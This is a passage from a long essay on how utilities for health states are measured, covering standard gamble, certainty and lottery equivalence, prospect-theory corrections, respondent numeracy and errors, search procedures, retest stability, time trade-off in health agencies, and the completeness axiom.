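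In *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, Morrison (2000) tested this idea more directly with 28 students at the University of Nottingham, who valued four injuries: the loss of a leg, paralysis of the arms and legs, deafness and brain damage. Each student first stated the gamble that was as good as living with the injury (a standard gamble), and then the certain outcome that was as good as that gamble (a certainty equivalence question). A week later the students chose between the starting point of each question and their own answer to it. Someone who has found her point of indifference should have no preference, but most students preferred their own answers. This preference was statistically significant for all four injuries in the certainty equivalence questions and for two of the four in the standard gambles.

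The results were most lopsided when Morrison compared the original injury with the certain outcome at the end of the chain. The students had implied that these were equally good by matching each to the same gamble. But for brain damage, 24 students preferred the final outcome, one was indifferent, and none preferred the brain damage. They had apparently twice asked for too much in return for whatever they were given first.

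Even when certainty equivalence is the only method used, the utility curve it produces depends on the probability in the gamble, so an adviser who uses even chances will measure a different curve from one who uses chances of three quarters. McCord and de Neufville (*Lottery Equivalents*, 1986) attributed this to the special appeal of a sure outcome. Their lottery equivalence method removes the sure outcome, and they reported experimental support for it, but the experiment had nine subjects and used hypothetical money, according to Andreoni and Sprenger (*Uncertainty Equivalents*, 2010).

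### Five methods, the same 65 students

The most thorough comparison comes from Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*. They recruited 65 economics students at the University of Murcia for five sessions of about an hour, at least a week apart, and used a different method in each. The students valued two health states. In state A, a person has some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression. State B is the same except that the person is also unable to work, study or take part in family and leisure activities. With each method, the students valued both states for durations of 13, 24 and 38 years.

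In one standard gamble, for example, the researchers asked students what chance of 38 healthy years, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as 38 years in state A. The median answer was 0.72. They then used each student's own answer in two more questions. For certainty equivalence, they asked how many years in state A would be as good as that gamble. For a method they call value equivalence, they asked how many healthy years the gamble would have to offer, at the same chance, to be as good as 38 years in state A. A consistent student would answer 38 both times, because she has already judged those options equal, but the median answers were 42 for certainty equivalence and 46 for value equivalence.

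The other two methods had no sure option. In lottery equivalence, students compared a 0.35 chance of 38 years in state A with a chance that varied of 38 healthy years. Both gambles otherwise led to death. The median answer was 0.17, so the utility is 0.17 / 0.35, or 0.49. In value lottery equivalence, both chances were 0.35 and the number of healthy years varied. The median answer was 18 years, which gives a utility of 18 / 38, or 0.47, if every year counts equally.

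| Method | Median answer | Utility of state A under expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence | 46 years | 0.87 |
| Standard gamble | 0.72 chance | 0.72 |
| Certainty equivalence | 42 years | 0.65 |
| Lottery equivalence | 0.17 chance | 0.49 |
| Value lottery equivalence | 18 years | 0.47 |

The standard gamble and lottery equivalence differ by 0.23. Neither calculation depends on how people value additional years of life, so that can't explain the difference. The gap between the top and bottom rows of the table was the largest in the experiment. It is 0.39 when the utilities are calculated person by person, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did, and 0.40 when they are calculated from the table's rounded medians.

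Of the 60 comparisons between pairs of methods across the two states and three durations, 44 showed statistically significant differences. The two methods without a sure option agreed with each other, but this would support McCord and de Neufville's proposal only if every year of life adds the same utility, because the agreement depends on that assumption. When the researchers allowed later years to count for less, as most evidence suggests they do, these two methods also disagreed, and the total number of significant differences was 45.

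The choices were hypothetical, and all the students went through the methods in the same order, which Bleichrodt and colleagues list as a weakness. They also had to leave 19 students out of the analysis of state B, because those students didn't always prefer living longer in that state. Practice doesn't seem to have helped, since the students' answers were no closer to expected utility in the later sessions.

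### Prospect theory and the correction built on it

The leading explanation for these gaps is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It is purely descriptive and differs from expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They are loss averse, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also weight probabilities, treating small ones as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

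Tversky and Kahneman described the weighting with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They also estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a number usually written λ. These values came from 25 people choosing between gambles for money.

In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used the theory to correct utility measurements, while keeping expected utility as the guide to the decision itself.

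Take the standard gamble, and suppose that the sure outcome is the reference point, as Hershey and Schoemaker proposed. If its utility is U, full health is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here w⁺ is the weighting for gains and w⁻ the weighting for losses. Solving for U gives

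U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Without weighting or loss aversion, this reduces to U = p. Suppose someone answers 0.90. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the 0.90 chance of a gain has a weight of 0.712 and the 0.10 chance of a loss has a weight of 0.170. Multiplying 0.170 by 2.25 gives 0.383, so

U = 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383) = 0.65

Weighting and loss aversion both push the answer up, and correcting for either one brings it down:

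| Stated probability | Corrected for weighting only | Corrected for loss aversion only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

For the surgery patient, the full correction lowers the utility of moderate pain from 0.92 to 0.69 and that of disability from 0.60 to 0.35. The adviser does not weight the probabilities in the decision itself, because that would build the distortion into the advice. Surgery now has an expected utility of 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.35, or about 0.85, and the drug has 0.69. With the patient's answers unchanged, surgery is better by 0.16, whereas the drug was better by 0.03 before the correction.

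### How well the correction works

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found that the correction removed the systematic differences between the standard gamble and certainty equivalence, even though Tversky and Kahneman had estimated the values it used from other people's choices about money.

The correction was less successful with the five methods in Murcia. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, 33 of the 60 differences remained significant. For state A at 38 years, the standard gamble falls from 0.72 to 0.44, certainty equivalence from 0.65 to 0.50, and value equivalence from 0.87 to 0.53. Value lottery equivalence stays at 0.47, because both of its gambles use the same probability. The range across these four methods shrinks from 0.40 to 0.09. But lottery equivalence rises from 0.49 to 0.70, because the correction assumes that people treat a 0.17 chance as 0.24 and a 0.35 chance as 0.34, and dividing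 the first weight by the second gives 0.70. Lottery equivalence was 0.23 below the standard gamble before the correction and is 0.26 above it afterward.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that their students gave little extra weight to chances between 0.10 and 0.20. When they estimated the weighting and loss aversion from the students' own answers, only 15 significant differences remained. Some improvement was inevitable because a model with more parameters will fit better. Four other alternatives to expected utility fitted the data less well.

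Lottery equivalence caused the same problem in an experiment with money. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) measured the utility of hypothetical sums between 5,000 and roughly 26,000 French francs. The trade-off method, direct judgments of how strongly people preferred one sum to another, and certainty equivalence with a one-third chance of the larger prize gave statistically indistinguishable utility curves. Certainty equivalence with a two-thirds chance gave a clearly different curve.

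Earlier research suggested that people treat a one-third chance at about face value but a two-thirds chance as about 0.51. The researchers therefore took the sum that people found as good as the two-thirds gamble, lowered its utility from 0.67 to 0.51, and adjusted the rest of the curve in the same way. All four curves then agreed. This is probably the best evidence for the correction, because the trade-off method needs no correction for weighting and so provides an independent check. But the researchers had also tried lottery equivalence, which partly disagreed with the other methods under expected utility and disagreed more after the correction. They suspect that people who have to answer with a probability pay too much attention to probabilities.

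Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, tested whether the correction makes the standard gamble internally consistent. He interviewed 30 people, mostly students, about lengths of healthy life. In one question, they compared 20 years for certain with a gamble between 40 years and immediate death. In another, the bad outcome was 10 years instead of death. The second answer, combined with the person's utility for 10 years, should give the same utility for 20 years as the first.

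Oliver made seven comparisons of this kind. Under expected utility, three showed significant differences, and the second value tended to be too high when he changed the bad outcome. Correcting for both probability weighting and loss aversion also left three significant differences, while correcting only for probability weighting left five and correcting only for loss aversion left one. He tentatively concluded that advisers should correct for loss aversion and leave the probabilities alone. But a test with 30 people can easily miss a real difference, so the contrast between one and three is weak evidence for his conclusion.

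Tversky and Kahneman's numbers may have been wrong for Oliver's respondents. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, avoided this problem by measuring weighting, loss aversion and the value of additional years separately for each person. Their 97 students valued three health states with the standard gamble and with time trade-off, two methods that should also agree. Before correction, the standard gamble gave higher values by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.13. After correction, the gaps were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

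The success depended on how the researchers described each person's weighting of probabilities. When they fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the same students' answers, along with a standard curve for the value of years, gaps of about 0.10 remained. An adviser may therefore need to measure each person's weights at several probabilities, which makes the interview considerably longer. The sessions in this experiment took about 55 minutes.

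The corrected values are also surprisingly low. The mildest state involved only slight problems with walking and usual activities. Correction lowered its standard gamble value from 0.75 to 0.51 and its time trade-off value from 0.67 to 0.49, whereas the official Dutch value is 0.88. Lipman and colleagues think their young, healthy sample and the wording of the questions may explain part of this. I think such low values are a serious problem for using the corrected numbers as advice, because a utility of 0.51 means that someone with these slight problems should accept a 48 percent risk of death to be rid of them.

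### Is certainty special?

Andreoni and Sprenger dispute that probability weighting is the right explanation at all. They paid 76 students at the University of California, San Diego, according to one of their choices. One option was a gamble that paid $10 with probability p and otherwise $30. The other paid $30 with probability q and otherwise nothing, and the researchers looked for the q that made the two equally good. Under expected utility, with the utility of nothing set at 0,

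q = 1 − p × (1 − u($10) / u($30))

A graph of q against p should therefore be a downward-sloping straight line, whatever the person's utilities are.

The line was almost straight up to a p of 0.75, where the average q was 61 percent. It then flattened, with an average q of 53.8 percent when p was 0.95 and 54.1 percent when p was 1. On average, the students therefore valued a certain $10 slightly more than a 95 percent chance of $10 with a 5 percent chance of $30, although the gamble could never pay less. About 38 percent of them made choices that implied such a preference. The bend was smaller with prizes of $30 and $50, and it didn't appear with $10 and $50.

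Probability weighting predicts a bend in the opposite direction. If people give too much weight to a 5 percent chance of $30, they should find the gamble especially attractive, and q should drop sharply when that chance disappears. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that many people like certainty itself. The same students' answers to certainty equivalence questions showed the usual pattern of probability weighting, but that pattern came from the students who had overvalued the certain $10. An analyst who saw only those answers would have wrongly attributed the pattern to distorted probabilities instead of a liking for certainty.

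If that is right, the sure option is the main source of error, and McCord and de Neufville were right to remove it. The agreement in Murcia between the two methods without a sure option supports this, provided every year of life counts equally, but the problems with lottery equivalence in the French experiment are evidence against it. Andreoni and Sprenger's results also come from choices about small sums of money, with no risk of death.

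### Whose loss aversion?

Most of the corrections above use averages, but an adviser is advising a single patient. Abdellaoui and colleagues defend using an average weighting function by arguing that expected utility also assumes the same function for everyone. It assumes that everyone takes probabilities at face value, which is further from the truth for most people. This is a good argument for estimating a group's average utility, but it is less convincing for an individual because people differ so much.

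The middle half of Lipman and colleagues' students had loss aversion values between 1.00 and 3.52. Suppose the surgery patient takes probabilities at face value, so that only loss aversion needs correcting. At a value of 1.00, her utility for pain stays at 0.92 and she should take the drug. At 3.52, it falls to 0.77 and surgery is worth about 0.84, so she should have surgery. The advice changes at about 1.7, well inside the range. Applying the average of 2.25 to every patient who gave her answers would mean recommending surgery to all of them, including those who aren't loss averse.

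The results from Murcia show that one model applied to everyone can fit individuals poorly. Bleichrodt and colleagues used the group's median values for every student and checked which theory came closest to each student's answers. For state B at 38 years, prospect theory came closest for about 80 percent of students. For state A at 13 years, it came closest for 41 percent, and expected utility with later years counting for less came closest for 38 percent.

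For individual clients, Bleichrodt and colleagues advise using several methods and checking whether the differences change the recommendation. If they do, they think it best to show the client the inconsistency and let her work out what she thinks. They would correct her answers with average values only when there isn't the time or training for this and her answers show the same pattern as their students' did.

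Even if the adviser could measure the patient's loss aversion perfectly, it would be unclear whether to correct for it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker treat loss aversion as a bias, but Lipman and colleagues decline to say whether it is irrational. The patient refused any risk of death above 8 percent. With a corrected utility of 0.69 for pain, the adviser would have to recommend a treatment with a 30 percent risk of death. If she understood the first question and still refuses after hearing the explanation, it is hard to see what would entitle the adviser to call 0.69 her utility.

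### Different tasks, different risks

The corrections also assume that each person has one underlying set of utilities, which the questions distort. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, give some reason to doubt this. They had 198 students at the University of Innsbruck complete four standard tasks for measuring attitudes to risk and paid them for one of the four. In one task, students collected boxes worth 50 cents each, knowing that one box in a hundred contained a "bomb" that would wipe out their earnings. The others were a certainty equivalence task, a list of ten choices between pairs of gambles, and a single choice from six gambles.

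Holzmeister and Stefan assumed expected utility and a utility curve with one parameter, which measures risk aversion. Each choice is compatible with a range of values for that parameter, and they counted two tasks as agreeing if the ranges overlapped. Each student did four tasks, which make six pairs, and on average a student's choices agreed in 2.8 pairs, compared with 1.3 for random choices. The overall pattern looked much like their simulation of students who treated each task as unrelated to the others.

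Averaged over all students, the estimates of risk aversion ran from 0.39 for the single choice to 0.84 for certainty equivalence. An even chance of €24 or nothing is worth €7.75 under the lower estimate and 33 cents under the higher one. Some of the disagreement may come from the assumed utility curve, since real utilities need not follow a formula with a single parameter.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. After each task the students rated how risky their decision had been, and the ratings closely followed the estimates. They knew they were taking more risk in some tasks than in others, so Holzmeister and Stefan hesitate to call the choices inconsistent. The students' scores on a numeracy test were almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how often their choices agreed, which suggests that recruiting people who are better with numbers wouldn't make the methods agree.

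## Standard gamble interviews with patients and the public

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from university students. The surgery patient may be older, ill and out of practice with percentages, so the students' results don't show whether she could answer the adviser's questions at all. Researchers have used standard gambles with patients and the public since at least the early 1980s, mostly to measure how much particular diseases reduce quality of life.

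### Finishing the interview

People who start an interview nearly always finish it. Luo, Wang and colleagues interviewed a random sample of the public in Singapore (*Measuring Health Preferences for Health Utilities Index Mark 3 Health States*, 2007). Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues interviewed staff and students at the American University of Beirut, nearly nine in ten of whom had a degree (*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 2020).

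But a completed interview can still contain many mistakes. Researchers can't compare a person's answers with her true utilities, so they check whether she values a clearly worse state above a better one. For *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017) recruited Korean adults in the street and asked them about eight liver conditions, which the researchers had sorted into three levels of severity. They classed respondents as inconsistent if they gave a more severe condition a higher utility than a less severe one.

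Blome, Kähler and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, used neither the interviewer nor the search. Melanoma patients in German clinics read a description of a year of drug treatment and its side effects, then wrote down the highest risk of sudden, painless death they would accept to avoid them. One sign of misunderstanding was giving blindness in both eyes a higher utility than blindness in one. Stein and colleagues relied instead on training their internet panel in advance.

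| Study | Respondents | Mode | Completion | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 245 members of the public | Interview | 95.1% finished every gamble | Interviewers saw full comprehension in only 75.0% |
| Kharroubi and colleagues | 126 university staff and students | Interview | 100% | 1.6% gave all eight states the same value |
| Ock and colleagues | 407 members of the public | Computer-assisted interview | 407 finished | 30.7% put conditions in the wrong order |
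| Blome and colleagues | 174 melanoma patients | Paper questionnaire | 86.2% returned it, with 1.0% of answers missing | 11.3% put states in the wrong order |
| Stein and colleagues | 112 trained members of the public | Website | 74% valued at least one state; 41% answered the average set | The website rejected illogical sequences |

The error rates differ partly because the studies checked for errors in different ways. In Beirut the researchers excluded only people who gave every state the same value, while the Korean respondents could make an error by misordering any of several pairs of conditions. All these checks miss some confused people, since someone who answers at random will put a pair in the right order about half the time.

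Ock and colleagues also asked their respondents to rate conditions from 0 to 100, and 84 people were inconsistent on this scale, compared with 125 on the gamble. Ock and colleagues conclude that the public finds the gamble harder to understand. That may be right, but the gamble also gave people more chances to be inconsistent. Each person valued five conditions with the gamble, which makes ten pairs, and four on the scale, which makes six. The gamble therefore allowed about two thirds more mistakes, and about half again as many people made at least one.

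The answers are better evidence of confusion. Among consistent respondents, the average utility fell from 0.85 for chronic hepatitis B to 0.40 for liver cancer that doctors could only palliate. Among inconsistent respondents, every average was between 0.50 and 0.57, and the highest was for this cancer. Selecting people because they put conditions in the wrong order is bound to flatten the averages somewhat. But the interviewers also began every search at 50 percent, and some people may have stayed near the first number they heard.

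An interviewer may not prevent such mistakes. Blome and colleagues copied their scenarios from an American study that used computerised interviews and a ping-pong search. In that study, 11.2 percent of patients put states in the wrong order, almost exactly the German rate. An earlier attempt to send patients a standard gamble by mail went worse, and the researchers judged it unfeasible because many patients plainly didn't understand the task.

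Completion rates also leave out everyone who never started. Stein and colleagues wrote to 5,320 people. Of these, 286 were willing to take part, and 112 of those came to a training session. Panel members who began a set of health states usually finished it, but a quarter of the panel did less than a fifth of the tasks. People from deprived areas were less likely to join, and less likely to take part if they did. Very few of those who declined said it was because they didn't understand the project. Most of the others had no time or no internet access.

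### Trouble with numbers

In a standard gamble, the patient must distinguish a 5 percent risk of death from a 10 percent risk and weigh the two in proportion to their size. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing Values for Health*, tested whether people who are bad with numbers can do this. They gave 96 women aged 50 to 79 a three-question numeracy test and measured each woman's utility for her own current health. If the measure works, women who describe their health as good should give it a higher utility than women who describe it as poor.

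| Method | Correlation, 0 or 1 question right | Correlation, all 3 right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Time trade-off | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| Rating scale | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Among the least numerate women, the standard gamble and time trade-off both produced correlations in the wrong direction. The standard gamble results are weak evidence, because there were only about 25 women in that group and 36 in the most numerate one, and neither group's correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the groups on time trade-off is too large to attribute to chance so easily. The rating scale worked for everyone, so the less numerate women evidently had views about their health that the other two methods did not capture.

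Half the women also valued breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis with the standard gamble and said how much they feared each. The disease a woman feared most had the lowest utility for 76 percent of the most numerate women and 35 percent of the least numerate, close to the 33 percent expected from picking one of the three diseases at random.

All of these women had finished high school and about half had a degree, yet a quarter of them got no more than one question right. McElderry, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios*, found even lower numeracy among 167 parents they interviewed in Indianapolis clinics. Half answered the first of three questions correctly, 30 percent the second and 4 percent the third. Numeracy didn't predict whether a parent gave high or low utilities, but this is little evidence that the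 less numerate parents understood the task, because a confused person can easily give an ordinary-looking number.

Later work on time trade-off gave a similar result. Oliveira, Agostinho and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health states*, asked 243 Portuguese adults to value states online, once with a form of time trade-off and once by describing the differences between states in words such as "weak" or "strong". The two sets of values agreed more closely for people with higher numeracy. Schooling is a poor substitute for a numeracy test, though. In the Korean survey, 30 percent of people with a college education and 31 percent of everyone else were inconsistent.

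### Refusing every risk

Some respondents refuse the gamble unless full health is certain. The interviewer then has to record a utility of 1 for the condition, as if it were no worse than full health. If the surgery patient answered this way about moderate pain, the adviser would recommend the drug as long as the operation carried any risk.

The clearest evidence on such refusals comes from Brazier and Dolan (2005), who interviewed 58 people at the University of Sheffield's medical school for *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*. Each person valued some states by ping-pong and others by titration, starting from a 100 percent chance of success. People refused every risk in 25 of 203 titration answers but only 6 of 203 ping-pong answers. If they had refused on a firm principle, the order of the questions shouldn't have mattered so much. In most of these gambles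 the bad outcome was very poor health instead of death, so this is evidence about risk in general.

Many apparent refusals may also come from steps that are too large. The titration list went from 100 to 95 percent, and someone willing to accept a 1 percent risk might well reject the gamble at 95. The German melanoma patients could write any number they liked, and half of them would accept no more than a 1 percent risk of death to avoid a year of treatment that had no side effects but required injections and blood tests. Steps as large as the list's would have made many of these patients look unwilling to take any risk, although they were willing to take a small one.

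Some people refuse to trade even when the question involves no probabilities. In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, an online time trade-off survey, 317 of 2,001 respondents would not give up any of their remaining life for better skin.

### The search and the gamble's outcomes

The best evidence that titration produces higher utilities than ping-pong is a randomized trial, *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and Goldstein, 1998). Healthy, paid volunteers were assigned to one of two computer programs that differed only in the search procedure. They valued life with two complications of Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder, using both the standard gamble and time trade-off. Titration raised the average values by 0.10 to 0.15. The choice between the standard gamble and time trade-off also affected the values, and the two effects were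 additive, so the value of one state could differ by as much as 0.28 depending on the combination of search procedure and elicitation method.

The volunteers answered again in the second and third weeks, and the gap between the two programs' results remained. If people had been gradually discovering a value they already held, the two groups' answers should have converged. Lenert and colleagues suspect that the interview partly creates the utilities it is supposed to measure.

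Brazier and Dolan's results are less clear. For the first four states that people valued, titration gave averages between 0.04 and 0.14 higher than ping-pong. Each group then switched to the other method for three more states, and the gap almost disappeared. Brazier and Dolan think the first method set a level that people carried over into the second. One respondent complained that the ping-pong search "yo's you around", while titration made people more cautious. The two versions differed in other ways too, because an interviewer ran the ping-pong search with a chance board, while people filled in the titration list themselves.

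A likely explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first number they see and don't move far enough from it. A titration that begins at 100 percent would then raise utilities. Stein and colleagues began theirs at the bottom, so if anchoring is the whole explanation, their method should have lowered utilities.

Asking for the number outright avoids the search but may also change the answer. The German questionnaire gave averages within 0.02 of those from the American interviews, but the medians differed by up to 0.21, and the two groups of patients were studied in different countries more than a decade apart. Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001), in *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview*, compared the two methods within one group of 149 patients with symptoms of depression. Blome and colleagues describe the agreement in that study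 as low.

Answers also depend on what the patient stands to win or lose. *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* (Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues, 1982) reports a study in which 64 patients valued a set of health states, first in gambles between perfect health and death, then in gambles with other health states as the outcomes. Under expected utility, a state should keep its value when the outcomes change, just as the surgery patient's pain had a utility of 0.92 whether the adviser used a direct or a chained gamble. But the patients' values changed significantly. The paper concludes that the standard gamble is internally inconsistent, and that this seriously limits its use in medicine.

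Some surveys, including the one in Beirut, use chained gambles to avoid mentioning death. The 1982 experiment suggests that gambles with death as the bad outcome would have given different values for the same health states.

### The word "cancer"

McElderry and colleagues asked parents of healthy children to imagine that their child was ill and could take a drug that might cure the illness but carried a risk. If the illness was responding to treatment, the risk was that it would become merely stable. If it was stable, the risk was that treatment would start to fail, and if treatment was already failing, the risk was death. Half the parents, chosen at random, read that the illness was "cancer" and the others that it was "a serious illness", but the descriptions were otherwise identical. Of the 319 parents approached, 199 agreed to take part and 167 finished.

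The median utility was 0.61 for cancer and 0.72 for the serious illness. Most of the evidence for a difference comes from the scenario where treatment was failing, with medians of 0.39 and 0.49. The differences were small enough to be chance when the illness was stable (0.69 and 0.74) or responding to treatment (0.88 and 0.90). The overall comparison also treats each parent's three answers as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

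A parent may have good reason to react to the word "cancer", which can bring to mind a relapse or years of check-ups that the description left out. The researchers think that many people also have too bleak a picture of childhood cancer, partly from films in which far more of the children die than in reality. An interviewer can't tell from a parent's utility how much each of these contributed to it. An adviser who describes a condition has to decide whether to name it, and that decision may affect the utility the patient gives.

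### Asking again later

Researchers usually report the stability of answers as an *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from changes between one interview and the next. A value of 1 means that everyone repeats their answer exactly, and 0 means that a person's first answer doesn't help predict their second.

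Feeny, Blanchard and colleagues (2004), in *The stability of utility scores*, asked hip replacement patients to value mild, moderate and severe arthritis several times before and after the operation. The correlations between repeated valuations ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The group averages (0.69, 0.61 and 0.41) were stable, even though the patients' utility for their own health rose from 0.59 to 0.76 after surgery.

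In Beirut, 21 people repeated the interview a few weeks later. On average their values moved by less than 0.01, and the correlation was 0.67. The correlation makes individuals look more consistent than they are, because it pools eight states of very different severity and nearly anyone will value a mild state above a terrible one both times. Six of the 21 reversed the order of the worst state and another severe one. Adolescents were less consistent in *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*. The rank correlations between two rounds of standard gambles were 0.37 and 0.25, where 1 means that the respondents came out in the same order both times.

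To see what such correlations mean for one patient, suppose that people's utilities for a condition have a standard deviation of 0.20 and that the correlation is 0.55, about the middle of the range for the hip patients. The typical error in a single answer is then

0.20 × √(1 − 0.55) = 0.13

If 100 people answer and their errors are independent, the typical error in the average is a tenth of 0.13, or 0.013. That is accurate enough for a health economist comparing two treatments. The surgery patient's adviser has a single answer of 0.92 and needs to know whether the patient's utility is above 0.89. An error of 0.13 is more than four times that 0.03 margin. Errors may well be smaller for mild conditions, because answers can't go above 1, but with an error of this size the adviser would have to interview her more than 50 times to be 95 percent sure that an average of 0.92 meant a utility above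 0.89. This also assumes that she forgets her earlier answers each time.

Other ways of valuing health show the same pattern. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, individuals' results from the two rounds agreed poorly for most of the values, but the group averages differed by only 0.004.

### Interviewers, boards and averages

Defenders of the standard gamble reply that a well-run interview makes it manageable. Three quarters of the respondents in Singapore called the gambles easy or very easy, compared with 70 percent for a rating scale. Wee, Li and colleagues (2008) held 62 longer interviews there for *Validity, feasibility and acceptability of time trade-off and standard gamble assessments*, and the median rating of the standard gamble for ease of understanding was 8 out of 10. In Beirut, a quarter of respondents found the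 task difficult, but none thought their own answers were poor.

Visual aids seem to help. In Sheffield, 88 percent of respondents felt they fully understood the ping-pong search, which came with a board and an interviewer, compared with 74 percent for the titration list. Sixteen of the 58 volunteered that the board made the task easier, although four found the props confusing. These ratings came from people who worked at a medical school, and some may have felt they understood the task when they did not.

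People who answer on a screen without an interviewer can give poor answers. In the dermatology survey, respondents spent ten seconds or less on 39 percent of their valuations. After removing people who rushed, contradicted themselves or gave uninformative answers, the researchers kept only 525 of the 1,684 who had been willing to trade any time. But having an interviewer does not guarantee consistent answers. The Korean interviewers had about two and a half hours of training, and nearly a third of their respondents were still inconsistent. Practice has limits too, since the effect of the search in Lenert's trial persisted after two rounds of repetition.

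The best part of the defence is that averaging removes errors that are as likely to be high as low, and the retest figures support this. But if a search procedure adds 0.10 to everyone's answer, the average of a thousand answers will also be 0.10 too high. Brazier and Dolan recommend moving away from large surveys toward longer interviews that give people time to reflect. That would suit the surgery patient, who needs her own utility rather than a precise average of other people's.

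### Time trade-off and the health agencies

Health economists use these values to calculate quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in a state valued at 0.70 counts as 0.70 of a healthy year. One of the most widely used sets of values is for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The EuroQol Group, the research network that developed it, adopted time trade-off for its national value sets, although only the standard gamble follows directly from expected utility theory.

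The decision to use time trade-off rather than the standard gamble rested more on performance than on theory. In *Valuing health states* (1996), Dolan, Gudex and colleagues argued that both methods make assumptions about people's preferences that are too restrictive to measure utility perfectly, so researchers might as well choose between them on the evidence. They tried each method with specially designed boards and with booklets that people filled in themselves. With boards, time trade-off did better than the standard gamble. The same British team used time trade-off for the survey that gave the EQ-5D its first large set of national values, and other countries followed. The EuroQol protocol for the newer version of the questionnaire, which has five levels of severity instead of three, adds simple choices between pairs of health states.

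Time trade-off doesn't require people to consider probabilities, but the later evidence doesn't show that they find it much easier than the standard gamble. Wee's respondents rated both methods equally easy and were almost evenly split over which they preferred. But the most severe state had a value of −0.18 with time trade-off and −19 with the standard gamble, because the usual formula for states worse than death produces huge negative numbers.

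Mistakes are also common. In *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, 44 percent of 1,296 respondents gave at least one inconsistent answer, though most were only slightly inconsistent. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* excluded 84 of 996 English respondents, most of them because they valued the worst possible state at least as highly as the mildest one they saw.

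Agencies that decide which treatments a health service should pay for generally prefer such ready-made values to new interviews. The methods manual that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence introduced in 2022, and was still using in 2025, favours the EQ-5D, with values that members of the public have given in a choice-based task, such as the standard gamble or time trade-off, rather than on a rating scale. Canada's guidelines also accept the Health Utilities Index and the SF-6D, whose developers used the standard gamble. Standard gamble results therefore still affect what health services buy, mostly through averages of answers that researchers collected more than twenty years ago.

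## Whether people have a single point of indifference

Each method described so far ends when the person finds two options exactly equal. The surgery patient's interview ended at a 92 percent chance of full health only because she couldn't choose. A different search might have stopped at 88 or 95 percent. If she can't choose at any chance between those two, she has no single utility for pain, and 0.92 is only where the search stopped.

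### The axiom its authors doubted

Completeness requires the patient to have a view about every pair of lotteries, but von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that "one may doubt whether a person can always decide" between two alternatives (quoted in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*). They thought a theory without the assumption was possible, with several utility numbers for each outcome instead of one, but they considered it more complicated and less satisfactory, and didn't develop it.

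The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to have an honest view. His example is someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, she prefers the gamble. But she is unwilling to name the exact chance at which she would switch, the number a standard gamble is supposed to find.

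Aumann's theory still gives such a person a utility function, in a weaker sense. If she prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Many different functions meet this condition, and none of them shows where she is undecided. (In a correction, Aumann (1964) added conditions that one of his theorems needed.)

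Dubra and colleagues use a whole set of functions instead. They drop completeness, keep independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and prove that there is a set U of utility functions for which

M ≼ L if and only if EU(M) ≤ EU(L) for every u in U

The person finds L at least as good as M only when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If her preferences are complete, the set contains only one function, apart from changes of scale.

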